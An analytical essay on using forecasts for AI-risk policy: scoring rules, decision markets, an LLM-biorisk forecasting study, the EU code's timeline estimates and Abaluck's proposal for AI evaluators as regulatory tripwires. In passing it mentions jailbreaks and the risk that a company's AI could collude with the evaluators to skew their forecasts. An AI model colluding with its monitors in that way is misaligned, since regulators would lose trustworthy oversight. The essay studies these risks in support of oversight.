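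Car insurers estimate a driver's risk from records of past accidents, and choosing a different set of records might change the estimate by 20 per cent. For extinction by AI, people have suggested comparisons with extinct animals, the Industrial Revolution and deadly accidents. None of these comparisons shows whether anyone will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. The institute's follow-up supports this objection. The worried group's comparison with large mammals and the sceptics' comparison with ordinary slow change are both reasonable, yet the two groups' estimates were more than 150 times apart.

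Theory can sometimes replace direct experience. Astronomers have never observed an asteroid strike that ended a civilisation, but they have counted thousands of small impacts and can work out how the frequency falls as size increases. Data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would have to be to darken the sky long enough to ruin farming.

Two years after the essay, nothing comparable existed for AI. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) found no consensus on the best available methods. It contrasted AI with nuclear power, where a landmark 1975 study estimated the chance of a reactor disaster by breaking it into smaller failures and combining their probabilities. That method works when engineers can list the ways a system might fail. Nobody can list them for a general-purpose AI system used in open-ended settings, so the objection about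 theory still holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that estimates are too high, because people who think AI will transform the world are more likely to study it, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. The meetup attendance figures make this plausible for the tournament's experts. But both groups in the tournament underestimated AI progress, so at least one estimate behind their forecasts was too low.

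### The forecaster who never goes below 1 per cent

Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters to show that a good record can't help. F always knows an event's true probability and reports it. G does too, except that G reports 1 per cent whenever the true probability is below that. The true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 per cent. They calculate that F would need to answer about a trillion questions under the Brier score, or about a hundred million under the logarithmic score, to have a 95 per cent chance of a better average score than G. They conclude that nobody could ever detect G's mistake.

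Call G's floor ε, which here is 0.01. When the true probability p is below ε, G's report costs an expected (ε − p)² in Brier score. When p is higher, G loses nothing. Averaged over all questions, F's advantage is

ε³ / 3 ≈ 0.0000003.

The number of questions needed depends on how much luck obscures this advantage. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that F and G answer different questions, so each score depends on which of that person's events happened to occur. The variance of a single Brier score is then about 0.039, and the gap between two scores has twice that. A 95 per cent chance of F leading requires an advantage 1.645 times the standard deviation of the average gap, so the number of questions each must answer is

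1.645² × 2 × 0.039 / (ε³/3)² ≈ 1.9 trillion.

Their trillion is therefore about right for the case they describe. But anyone who wanted to compare two forecasters would give them the same questions. F and G would then have identical scores on the 99 per cent of questions where they agree, and luck on those would cancel out. The variance of the gap falls from 0.078 to about ε⁴/3, and the number needed becomes

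1.645² × (ε⁴/3) / (ε³/3)² ≈ 8.1 / ε² ≈ 81,000.

| | Different questions | Same questions |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 1.9 trillion | 81,000 |
| Logarithmic score | 2 billion | 110,000 |

The two billion is higher than Narayanan and Kapoor's hundred million because they left out the constants and worked out only how the number grows as ε shrinks. The figures for shared questions are rough, since only about 800 of the 81,000 events would have a true probability below 1 per cent, and only about four of those would happen.

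All the evidence comes from those 800 questions, so a researcher could ask only about events this rare. A large exaggeration would show up in fewer questions. Suppose someone gives 1 per cent to each of 300 unrelated events whose true chance is one in a million. Almost certainly none will happen, but if 1 per cent were right, the chance of seeing none would be only 5 per cent. Researchers can therefore detect overestimates of rare events, contrary to what Narayanan and Kapoor say.

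Their warning still holds for the scores that platforms usually publish. Unlike F and G, real people don't agree exactly on every ordinary question. If F and G were equally accurate on ordinary questions but their answers typically differed by ten percentage points, luck on those questions would again hide G's mistake. Detecting it in an overall average would take roughly 160 billion shared questions.

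Smaller probabilities are also harder to check. With a floor of 0.1 per cent instead of 1, the test would need about 8,000 shared questions on events rarer than that. The questions would also need to have answers within a few years, so they would cover events such as large earthquakes, coups and bank failures. Somebody who forecasts all of those well might still have no skill at forecasting AI extinction. This earlier objection about comparable events weakens extinction forecasts far more than the statistical problem does.

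Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that, under the logarithmic score, an unsure forecaster should report the high end of her range, because assigning zero probability to something that then happens brings an infinite penalty. In a footnote they correct this to the average of the range, so someone who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 0.01 per cent or 1 per cent should report 0.505 per cent. They regard that number as misleading, but it is the right one for a decision, because it is the probability she should assign to the disaster given her beliefs.

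### Hickman's reply

In a 2024 reply, Molly Hickman, who had worked on the tournament before joining Metaculus, argued that everyone in the debate makes forecasts, whether or not they use numbers. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves write that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. That is a forecast about the same unprecedented event, and they have no better record to support it. They answer that people who want restrictions carry the burden of proof, which may be a good principle for a free society but isn't evidence that the risk is low.

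Hickman thinks numbers make disagreements clearer. In her example, one person puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and another at 10 per cent. Then a cyberattack using AI shuts down the US power grid for a day. The first person, who had given such an attack a 1 per cent chance, raises her estimate of extinction to one in a thousand. The second, who had given it an 80 per cent chance, moves only to 10.2 per cent.

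The first person's numbers are inconsistent. A 1 per cent chance of an attack, times a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction after it, gives a one-in-100,000 chance of extinction from an attack alone, ten times her original estimate. The error supports Hickman's point about clarity, because nobody could have found it if she had written "very unlikely". But it also shows how easily people who work with probabilities for a living make mistakes with tiny ones. Karger admits in Rodriguez and Harris that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains".

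Her best evidence that crowds can handle unusual events is Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Forecasters on Metaculus put the chance at 34 per cent in mid-December 2021, 45 per cent in late January and 70 per cent on 11 February, while some commentators were still writing that Russia would not invade. Russia invaded on 24 February. The crowd made sense of conflicting news, but it had many past invasions of neighbouring countries and reports of troop movements to go on, and the answer came within weeks.

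Narayanan and Kapoor complained that a second tournament might produce different numbers. Hickman replied that this is an advantage, because forecasts ought to change as evidence comes in. She is right about changes caused by new evidence, but Narayanan and Kapoor were also worried about changes caused by different wording, and the surveys of AI researchers show that these can be large.

The two sides are closer on near-term forecasts. Hickman would trust people less about AI risk if AI progress kept surprising them. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that skill at forecasting AI milestones is measurable and useful, if the milestones are meaningful. They accepted a 96 per cent Metaculus forecast of "human-machine intelligence parity" by 2040, but thought it unimportant for policy because the test consisted of graduate exams in mathematics, physics and computer science.

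### What the two medians would justify

In the opening hypothetical example, where a disaster would cost $10 trillion, the cost-benefit rule supports reporting and inspections whether the government uses the experts' median or the superforecasters'. It does not support a long halt in either case. The choice of forecast matters only for compulsory security and testing, which would cost $20 billion and be worth $30 billion at the experts' median but only $3.8 billion at the superforecasters'.

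Both groups could be wrong even where they agree. If the true figure were 0.01 per cent, even the inspections would cost ten times what they were worth. Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid this problem by choosing policies that help even if the risk is negligible. Inspections might qualify if they also caught fraud or security flaws. Applied strictly, though, this rule means treating the probability of extinction as zero, which would exclude compulsory testing even if the experts' 3 per cent were correct.

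Both medians are also for extinction, and $10 trillion is far too low an estimate of that loss. If the loss were a hundred times larger, the halt would break even at a risk of 0.25 per cent, so even the superforecasters' 0.38 per cent would justify it. But no track record can distinguish a risk of 0.25 per cent from one of 0.38 per cent.

Some of the sceptics in the follow-up didn't think the difference between the groups mattered much for policy. One compared a 1 per cent and a 25 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying, and wrote that "both forecasts easily cross the threshold of being 'too damn high'". Under the cost-benefit rule, both forecasts justify the halt if the loss exceeds $250 trillion, which is only about two years of world output. But that calculation relies on a made-up assumption that the halt would remove 40 per cent of the risk.

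## Forecasts of what a policy would change

The surveys and the tournament mainly covered how dangerous AI is, not how much of the danger a policy would remove. To estimate a policy's effect, officials can compare forecasts of the chance of disaster with the policy and without it. But governments take drastic measures when they are already worried, so a measure that works can appear to make disaster more likely.

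### What a bare probability leaves out

Suppose a crowd puts the chance of a $10 trillion AI disaster at 5 per cent, and a minister is considering compulsory testing that would cost $20 billion. If most of the danger comes from careless companies in her own country, testing might cut the chance to 3 per cent and be worth $200 billion. If most of it comes from systems built abroad, testing might cut the chance only to 4.9 per cent and be worth $10 billion. The 5 per cent forecast is correct in either case, so it doesn't help her choose.

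Sarma and colleagues recommend conditional questions, such as how a different investment or diplomatic strategy would change when human-level AI is expected to arrive. They expect senior officials will have to organise this, because it rarely happens by itself.

The condition also has to be something a government can choose. The LEAP panel gave separate forecasts of catastrophe for slow and rapid AI progress, but a government can't directly choose slow progress. To use these forecasts, it would also need to know how much a particular law would slow AI down, and whether a slowdown forced by law would be as safe as one that happened because the research got harder.

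### Epidemics with help from AI

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, came closer to what officials need. They asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They then asked how those estimates would change under 13 assumptions about what language models could do, and with safeguards in place.

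One set of safeguards would have AI companies keep their leading models' weights private and block "jailbreaks", the tricks that get a model to ignore its rules. The other would legally require companies that sell synthetic DNA to screen their customers and orders.

| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test | 1.5% |
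| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with both sets of safeguards | 0.4% |

The estimated effect of the safeguards is the difference between the last two rows, 0.85 percentage points. The study's abstract gives the 1.5% and 0.4% figures but omits the 1.25%, so someone reading only the abstract could easily subtract 0.4 from 1.5 and overstate the effect. If such an epidemic did $1 trillion of damage, a reduction of 0.85 points would prevent an expected $8.5 billion of damage a year, which a health ministry could compare with the cost of screening. That estimate applies only once AI has made the virus so easy to produce.

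Some of the experts had attended workshops on AI and biosecurity, and people who go to those may be more worried than other biologists. This probably didn't affect the results much, because the superforecasters gave similar answers about how AI capabilities would change the risk.

Most participants expected AI to match the virologists only after 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025, within months of the survey. A ministry relying on the forecasts would have planned for a risk of 0.3 per cent into the 2030s. Despite the error in timing, the conditional forecast of what would follow once AI matched the virologists could still be right.

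A later survey casts doubt on the 1.5 per cent too. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, put nearly the same question to 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists after o3 had passed the test. Their median was 0.3 per cent again. The comparison is rough because the people were different, but if the earlier conditional forecast had been sound and widely shared, the new figure should have been much closer to 1.5. Some respondents may not have heard about o3's result, and others may have decided that a troubleshooting test matters less than it had seemed to as a hypothetical.

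The survey's main purpose was to predict the results of a randomised trial by Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. For eight weeks, 153 novices attempted laboratory work involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to language models, 5.2 per cent completed all three core tasks, compared with 6.6 per cent of those with only the internet, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The median forecaster had expected 27 per cent and 12 per cent respectively. Once respondents knew the results, their median estimate of the epidemic risk fell to 0.2 per cent.

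Forecasters expected AI to pass the test much later than it did and to help novices much more than it did. The trial used models from the summer of 2025, so it is weak evidence about later ones. Respondents said they would put the risk at 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial in 2026 found 25 per cent succeeding with AI and 5 per cent without it.

### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

Williams and colleagues asked for conditional forecasts directly, but such forecasts can also be inferred from prices in a decision market. Suppose two contracts each pay $1 if a serious AI accident happens by 2030. One applies only if parliament passes a licensing law, and the other only if it doesn't. The organisers cancel all trades in the contract that doesn't apply and refund the money. If the first contract trades at 4 cents and the second at 6, traders seem to think the law would cut the risk by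 two percentage points.

Robin Hanson, who helped design the Pentagon's market, wants to use prices like these to decide which laws to pass. *Futarchy* describes his system, in which people would "vote on values, but bet on beliefs". Elected representatives would define a measure of national welfare, perhaps starting with economic output and adding health, leisure or inequality. A proposal would become law whenever market prices clearly implied that it would raise that measure.

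He argues that countries keep adopting policies that knowledgeable people could have told them were bad. Putting the experts in charge wouldn't work, because they might serve their own interests and would soon stop being the relevant experts. A market pays anyone who can correct its price, and uninformed traders lose money until they stop trading.

The system would work badly for extinction, because traders care only about money they will be alive to spend. For example, a pause in AI development might lower welfare by 1 per cent but cut the chance of extinction from 4 to 2 per cent. Traders can collect their winnings only in futures without extinction, and in those futures the pause just lowers welfare, so market prices would favour rejecting it.

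Long-term questions may also attract too few traders. Hanania, a commentator who used to expect prediction markets to transform the search for truth, points out that these markets are zero-sum before fees, whereas shares gain value on average. People who know a lot about economic growth have better uses for their money than locking it up for years in bets against one another. Some platforms now pay interest on the money held, which helps. Decision markets make the problem worse, because a trader who studies a policy carefully and predicts its effects correctly only gets her stake back if the government doesn't adopt it.

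### How a useful pause can look harmful

Even with plenty of traders and perfect prices, a decision market estimates the chance of disaster *given* that a policy is adopted, which can be very different from the chance that adopting it would *produce*.

Suppose that in a fifth of possible worlds AI is dangerous, with a 10 per cent chance of disaster if nobody pauses development. In the rest the chance is 0.5 per cent. A pause halves the risk in either kind of world. The government can't tell for certain which kind it is in but has some idea, so it pauses in 80 per cent of the dangerous worlds and 10 per cent of the safe ones. Out of a thousand worlds:

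| | Dangerous worlds | Safe worlds | Expected disasters | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government pauses | 160 | 80 | 8.2 | 3.4% |
| Government doesn't pause | 40 | 720 | 7.6 | 1.0% |

Pausing in all thousand worlds would give a 1.2 per cent chance of disaster, half the 2.4 per cent chance if none paused. The forecasts of 3.4 per cent with a pause and 1.0 per cent without one are both exactly right, but they make the pause look as if it more than triples the risk, because two-thirds of the worlds with a pause are dangerous ones. A rule that banned pauses whenever the conditional forecast was higher with one would do real damage.

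The pseudonymous blogger Dynomight, in *Futarchy's fundamental flaw*, compares this with research on vitamin D. People with high vitamin D levels are about 56 per cent as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, mostly because they are also richer, thinner and less likely to smoke. Randomised trials suggest that taking the vitamin helps a little at most.

The problem has arisen in a real prediction market, though one that used internet points. In 2022 its prices implied an 18 per cent chance of a nuclear launch if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine and 5.4 per cent if it didn't. Dynomight, in *Prediction market does not imply causation*, thinks traders probably expected a no-fly zone to cause escalation. But the prices would look much the same if declaring one merely revealed that NATO's leaders were aggressive and likely to do other dangerous things.

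Whether this matters depends on how the official uses the forecast. If she has just heard that an AI model matches expert virologists, a conditional forecast is useful because it reflects everything the news implies, including that AI is improving faster than expected. If she is deciding whether to impose screening, she needs only the change in risk that the screening would cause.

### Deciding at the right moment

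Hanson calls this problem decision selection bias, and he had already listed it among the difficulties in the slides for his 2002 talk, *Conditional Markets*. In *Decision Selection Bias*, he argues that conditional and causal estimates differ only when the decision rests on information that the prices don't include. On his account, a government should let the market decide, or let people who know what officials know trade in it, and should announce clearly when the decision is coming.

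In the pause example, suppose the government bases its decision on a secret warning, which it receives in 80 per cent of the dangerous worlds and 10 per cent of the safe ones. If traders saw the warning too, they would put the chance of disaster at 6.8 per cent without a pause and 3.4 per cent with one. If they knew there had been no warning, they would put it at 1.0 and 0.5 per cent respectively. The forecasts now correctly show the pause as useful in both cases.

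Dynomight replies with a two-coin example that handing the decision to the market isn't enough. Coin A lands heads 60 per cent of the time. Coin B is a trick coin with a 59 per cent chance of always landing heads and a 41 per cent chance of always landing tails. The organisers will flip whichever coin has the higher price, pay $1 for heads, and refund everyone who bet on the other coin. Coin A is the better choice, but traders who expect to learn the truth about B before the market closes should pay almost $1 for it. If B always lands heads, they collect $1. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organisers flip A, and the traders get their money back.

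Bolton Bailey turned this into a real market, in which the truth about B came out 24 hours before the close. Traders bid B far above A, as Dynomight had predicted, but the prices were right again by the close. Dynomight then described a version in which the prices might stay wrong. Each day there is a 1-in-30 chance that the market closes immediately and an equal chance that the truth about B comes out. A trader should then pay about 74 cents for B, so if the market closes before the truth comes out, the organisers flip the worse coin.

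In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, Hanson accepts that both cases produce misleading prices. He says that in both, traders set prices, then information arrives, then somebody decides, and that organisers can avoid this sequence. If nobody knows when the decision will come, he would hold a new market just before each possible date, with waiting as an option.

Hanson and Dynomight now mostly agree about the mathematics, but they disagree about how often a real government could arrange things as Hanson suggests. For a company thinking of firing its chief executive, he may well be right that serious errors are rare. AI policy looks much less suited to his approach. Officials learn about dangerous systems from classified intelligence and companies' confidential tests, which they can't publish before every decision, and letting them bet on their own policies would create obvious problems. They also tend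 to act after an incident, at a time nobody chose. And if a public warning made a pause almost certain, bets on what would happen without one would almost certainly be refunded, so few people would price them carefully.

### Deciding by dice

Changing the payout formula doesn't solve the problem either. Dynomight proves that no formula can make people bid their true beliefs if the market always refunds bets on options it rejects. Two traders might agree about what would happen in cases where the market approves a policy, but disagree about what would have happened in cases where the market rejects it. Every formula gives them the same expected winnings, so their bids can't reveal the disagreement.

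The solution is to make some decisions at random. In one version, the government rolls a 20-sided die. If it rolls 1 to 19, it refunds all the bets and decides however it likes, using the prices as a guide. If it rolls a 20, the bets stand and it decides by coin toss. Because bets count only when the decision is random, traders can't treat the decision as evidence about the world, so in the pause example they would settle on the correct figures of 1.2 and 2.4 per cent.

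The direct cost is low for a test of whether a trillion-dollar measure works. The government in the example faces an average disaster risk of 1.58 per cent if it uses its own judgement and 1.8 per cent if it tosses a coin. Using the coin one time in twenty therefore adds about 0.011 percentage points to the risk, an expected cost of $1.1 billion if a disaster costs $10 trillion. The method is harder to defend politically, because a minister might have to explain after a disaster that she had left a dangerous system running because of a random draw. Even Dynomight, who likes the method, hopes that NATO won't use it to decide on no-fly zones.

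Randomising also discourages traders. If bets stand only one time in twenty, a trader who expects to earn 20 per cent on a bet that stands can expect only 1 per cent overall, which is less than a savings account would pay.

Hanson suggests a milder version, in which a government cancels a random 5 per cent of the changes it would otherwise have made. It would then never impose a policy that it had meant to reject. One reader asked under his post whether traders would need separate bets on the random cancellations, and in the pause example they would. Cancelling 5 per cent of pauses raises the chance of disaster given no pause only from 1.0 to 1.1 per cent, which still makes pausing look terrible. Comparing the cancelled pauses alone with the ones that went ahead gives 6.8 against 3.4 per cent, which is the true effect in the worlds where the government wanted to pause. (Hanson had in mind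 a system in which prices make the decisions, where there should be less bias to remove.)

A much easier option for a prediction poll is to ask directly about cause and effect. Organisers could tell forecasters to suppose that a court had ordered a pause for reasons unrelated to the danger. Forecasters would know what to estimate, but nobody could score their answers unless a court really ordered such a pause.

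### Briefing policymakers

Metaculus ran a two-day workshop on AI policy with the Future of Life Institute, the group behind an open letter calling for a six-month pause in the most advanced AI development. Aldred (2023) reports in *AI Risk & Policy Forecasts from Metaculus & FLI's AI Pathways Workshop* that about 20 subject experts and professional forecasters took part, with five or six answering a typical question. They started from four scenarios for 2030, identified developments that might lead to each, and estimated how US policies would change the odds.

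One question was whether AI agents would begin to improve the software that lets them act independently, and so keep making themselves more capable. The median forecast was 90 per cent without API restrictions, which would limit models sending requests to themselves through their own interfaces, and 67 per cent with them. Adding export controls that would make it illegal to publish the most powerful models openly lowered the forecast to 60 per cent. Participants were most optimistic about these two policies, but gave API restrictions only a 7 per cent chance of being in place by 2027, and both policies together a 5 per cent chance.

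Those figures can mislead in the same way as the pause example. If API restrictions have a 7 per cent chance and both policies together have a 5 per cent chance, then five out of seven futures with API restrictions also have export controls. The chance of self-improvement averages 67 per cent across all seven and is 60 per cent in those five, so it must be about 85 per cent in the other two. API restrictions alone would then cut the chance from 90 per cent to about 85, not to 67. With so few people answering, the forecasts may not be consistent enough to support this calculation, but a legislator who passed only the API restrictions could get a much smaller reduction than expected.

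The workshop also produced evidence that danger leads to regulation. Participants put the chance of limits on the computing power used for training by 2025 at 10 per cent, rising to 30 per cent if a "moderate" AI catastrophe came first. The bar for "moderate" was low, since any disaster counted if it led a senior minister in one of five major powers to express concern publicly. If governments restrict AI mostly after bad news, comparing futures with and without restrictions will tend to make the restrictions look less useful than they are. Aldred cautions against treating the forecasts as fully authoritative.

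The Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, ran a competition meant to be closer to the way officials work. The organiser complains that most writing on AI policy reads like a literature review, when an official may have 15 minutes to read a brief and 48 hours to make a recommendation. The centre published forecasts on five subjects, including autonomous weapons and AI's effect on jobs, and asked people to turn them into advice for a named political leader, using a four-page template like those officials use. It received 29 entries, including advice to India on a crash in the market for AI chips and to Britain on autonomous weapons. Judges with government and military experience graded them, and the centre planned to help the best entrants reach decision-makers.

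The organiser describes policy as two predictions, one about what is likely to happen and one about how an intervention would change it. The centre's forecasters supplied the first prediction. Each entrant had to estimate alone how much the recommended policy would help, and nobody will score those estimates.

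## Forecasts inside AI rules: the EU code and a proposed tripwire

Officials were free to ignore the forecasts from the biology study and the AI policy workshop. The European Union asks developers of the most advanced AI models to estimate when those models will become more dangerous, and lets them draw on joint industry forecasts. These estimates have some legal force, but no particular number obliges anyone to act. Jason Abaluck, an economist at Yale, proposes that regulators halt development whenever AI systems forecast a chance of disaster above a set threshold. He hasn't settled on the threshold, and nobody has yet shown that AI systems can forecast catastrophes.

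### What developers must estimate

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models on the market. Independent experts wrote a code of practice that describes one way to meet these duties. According to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), signing is voluntary, and the signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

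Each signatory to that chapter writes a safety framework, which explains how it will assess its models' risks and decide whether they are acceptable. For a risk such as help with biological weapons, the company defines tiers of increasing danger. The tiers must be measurable and based on what models can do, and at least one must be higher than any the company's model has reached.

For each risk with tiers, Measure 1.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires signatory companies to estimate when they "reasonably foresee" having a model above the "highest systemic risk tier already reached" by their earlier models. The estimates can be date ranges or probability distributions, and companies must explain the assumptions and uncertainties behind them. The estimates "may take into account aggregate forecasts, surveys, and other estimates produced with other providers".

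A company might, for example, report a 20 per cent chance of passing its next biological tier within six months and a 60 per cent chance within a year. The framework also has to describe the protections the company would need at each tier. Suppose the protections for the next tier take nine months to build. If the company starts work only when a test shows that its model has passed the tier, it must hold the model back for nine months or release it without the protections. If it starts earlier because of a forecast, it may have them ready in time.

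The code is less demanding about the probability of harm itself. Companies must estimate it, but they may give a percentage range or just a word such as "moderate", so an official could find that two companies' frameworks state it in different forms.

### A joint forecast by rival companies

On 27 March 2026 the code's signatories discussed producing the aggregate forecasts twice a year, anonymised and industry-wide. The idea is appealing because each company knows things about its unreleased models that outsiders don't. People inside OpenAI, for instance, were much better placed than the experts in the biology study to see how soon one of its models would match top virologists.

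A joint forecast would first need a common question. Each company defines its own tiers, so at one company "the next tier" could mean a model that helps trained biologists, and at another it could mean a model that helps complete beginners. Averaging the companies' dates would then mix forecasts of different events.

Suppose the companies do agree on a tier, and three of them put their own chances of passing it within a year at 10, 30 and 60 per cent. The median is 30 per cent and the mean is 33. But a regulator preparing for the first such model needs the chance that *any* of the three will build one. If their progress is unrelated, that chance is

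1 − (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.4) ≈ 75 per cent.

If all three depend on the same advances, it could be as low as 60 per cent. Either figure is about twice the average, so a report giving only the average would make the danger look much further off than the companies believed.

Anonymity would protect commercial plans and might make companies more candid, but nobody could keep a record of which companies forecast well, or give their answers more weight. It might also be hard to preserve. The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have to follow it. If one company in a group that small forecast 90 per cent within three months, people would try to guess which one it was.

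Published accounts of later meetings don't suggest that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, has adopted the idea. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026) lists the safety topics at the signatories' July meeting as monitoring how people use models after release and what a company may do when a competitor releases something unsafe. In November the AI Office discussed the first tasks for its independent scientific advisers. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* lists model evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological and nuclear risks, but not forecasting.

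The AI Office may also have lacked the staff. When the code came out in July 2025, the experts who had led the drafting complained that nobody at the office had the job of following developments at the frontier and working out what they meant for its work. They asked for a foresight unit with strong technical staff. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by November 2026 the office was at least giving its advisory bodies a review of recent technical developments, including incidents and the automation of AI research. Such a review could supply evidence for forecasts, but someone would still have to make the forecasts.

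### How much legal force the estimates have

The duties in the AI Act are binding, and following the code is one accepted way to show compliance. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, signatories may rely on the code to demonstrate compliance with Article 55, which contains the duties for the riskiest models, but a company that opts out of a chapter loses that benefit. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. A signatory that left out its timeline estimates would be departing from the document it uses to show compliance. A developer that hasn't signed doesn't have to provide these estimates, but must show in some other way that it meets the same duties.

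Enforcement has begun. From 2 August 2026 the Commission could demand information, get access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that developers of models with systemic risk got extra questions about Article 55.

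A forecast that turns out wrong is probably not a breach of the code. Under Measure 1.1, a company only has to state what it can reasonably foresee and give its reasons, and the AI Office has to treat companies' statements about future developments as subject to change. The office receives the unredacted framework within five business days of its confirmation, so it can compare the forecast dates with what happens later.

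The estimates matter more because of Measure 4.2, which lets a company proceed with a model only if the risks are acceptable. If the risks are unacceptable, or if the company can reasonably foresee that they soon will be, it must address them before proceeding. It may have to withhold, restrict or withdraw the model, and it must add protections and reassess the risks.

Imagine a company whose own framework gives a 70 per cent chance of passing a tier within three months, when the protections for that tier are nowhere near ready. It could hardly argue later that the problem was unforeseeable. With an estimate of 5 per cent, it might. The code doesn't define how likely or how soon a problem has to be, so the company makes the first judgement and the AI Office can challenge it. (This also gives companies a motive to report late dates.)

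Another clause requires companies to leave a safety margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable, and that margin has to allow for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If a company's last three timeline estimates were each a year too late, the AI Office could reasonably ask for a wider margin next time. The clause doesn't specify how to measure accuracy or how much wider the margin should be.

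Uuk also describes an open letter to EU leaders, whose signatories object that the most demanding duties depend on companies' own declarations. They want the EU to be able to verify claims about computing power and test results. Timeline estimates are harder to verify than those claims. The AI Office can check a company's reasoning when it receives an estimate, but it can check the estimate itself only after a model has passed the tier, which may be too late to help.

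### Abaluck's tripwire

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) proposes that the companies no longer make the forecasts themselves. He argues that AI companies take too much risk because they don't bear all the losses a disaster would cause, and that rules that apply only after a model shows a dangerous ability may take effect too late.

1. A government agency, or an outside body working for one, builds several AI forecasters, which he calls evaluators, on top of different leading models.
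2. Each evaluator can read, but not change, the code, training runs and research notes of every leading AI company.
3. Each one separately forecasts the chance of specified disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company's current and planned research continues.
4. A rule fixed in advance turns the various risks into one headline number.
5. If the number passes a threshold, development pauses and people carry out an extensive audit.
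6. Work resumes when the forecast chance of disaster, given resumption, has fallen for a fixed period.

Companies above a certain size or capability would also need permission for any training run or release whose forecast risk was too high. The evaluators would have to match human forecasters before regulators relied on them. Until then, Abaluck would supplement the evaluators with less frequent forecasts from superforecasters.

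He prefers AI to people mainly because it can update its forecasts continually. It can also cover many more questions than a prediction market, which needs enough traders on each contract. Most of the forecasters would be machines, but he would still give market prices to the evaluators, and he suggests that companies give employees money that they must use to trade on internal markets.

A crowd of machines may be less of a crowd than it looks. Leading models learn from much of the same text, so they may make the same mistakes. If the errors of any two evaluators have a correlation of ρ, averaging n of them leaves this share of one evaluator's error variance:

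ρ + (1 − ρ)/n.

Averaging five evaluators' forecasts reduces the variance to 36 per cent of a single forecast's if their correlation is 0.2, but only to 84 per cent if it is 0.8, so in the second case the last four evaluators add very little. Abaluck also wants models of different origins because a company's AI might collude with the evaluators and persuade them to give misleading forecasts. He would keep companies from knowing which models the regulator uses, and impose harsh penalties for any detected contact between the two.

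Companies would worry about their secrets. If a version of Anthropic's Claude read all of OpenAI's code, for example, Anthropic might learn how OpenAI's systems work. Abaluck would therefore run the evaluators in secure facilities with no outgoing network connection. The evaluators would output only probabilities and, for the regulator, sealed explanations.

A company could also keep documents from the evaluators, so he proposes audits, heavy fines, loss of the right to train or release advanced models and, in serious cases, criminal charges. Those might deter executives, but he concedes that preventing AI systems from hiding code is probably impossible. He suggests that the evaluators account for possible hidden code in their forecasts, though they would have to estimate its extent from whatever evidence remained visible.

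### A question that someone can settle

Abaluck wants each forecast to be as precise as a contract on a commercial prediction market. He lists five things that a question must specify and gives an example about a future OpenAI model.

| Part of the question | Abaluck's example |
|---|---|
| The condition | OpenAI releases GPT-7 for general use through its programming interface before 1 June 2028, without enhanced biological safeguards |
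| The outcome and how severe it must be | A biological incident involving AI kills at least 1 million people |
| The deadline | 1 June 2029 |
| The place and population | People anywhere in the world |
| The model's causal role | The incident would not have happened without access to GPT-7, or that access contributed substantially |

This is far more exact than the extinction questions in the surveys of AI researchers, but some difficulties remain. If OpenAI released the model in January 2028, the question would cover about 17 months of use. If it waited until the end of May, the question would cover only 12, so the risk would be lower even if the model were no safer. Setting the deadline at one year after release would solve this.

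The causal test is harder to fix. After an epidemic, investigators might never find out who made the virus, let alone whether that person could have made it without GPT-7. Two honest judges could resolve the same question differently, so forecasters would have to predict how the judge would rule as well as whether an epidemic would happen.

The condition covers only a release without the extra safeguards. A regulator would need a second forecast for a release with them, and could then treat the difference as a rough estimate of what the safeguards achieve. Abaluck agrees that officials ideally need to know how each possible intervention would change the risk, but he leaves such forecasts aside because they depend heavily on the intervention's details. In his view, a high conditional forecast shows that some action is needed, but not which one. Yet his scheme specifies a pause when the threshold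 is crossed.

### The missing threshold

Abaluck says that a chance of extinction above 10 per cent within the next year would require immediate action. He also recognises that a much smaller risk could justify a shutdown, and he leaves the choice of threshold to separate analysis.

The cost-benefit rule shows why the threshold is so hard to set. If a pause costs $100 billion and halves the chance of a $10 trillion disaster that year, it breaks even when that chance is 2 per cent. If the disaster is extinction and the government counts future generations, the loss might be a hundred times larger, and the break-even point falls to 0.02 per cent. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median forecast of extinction by 2100 was 3 per cent. Spread evenly over the years, that is about 0.04 per cent a year, enough to start a pause at once, while the superforecasters' median of 0.38 per cent is about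 0.005 per cent a year, which is too low to start one. Legislators would have to decide how much future generations should count, because forecasters can't settle that.

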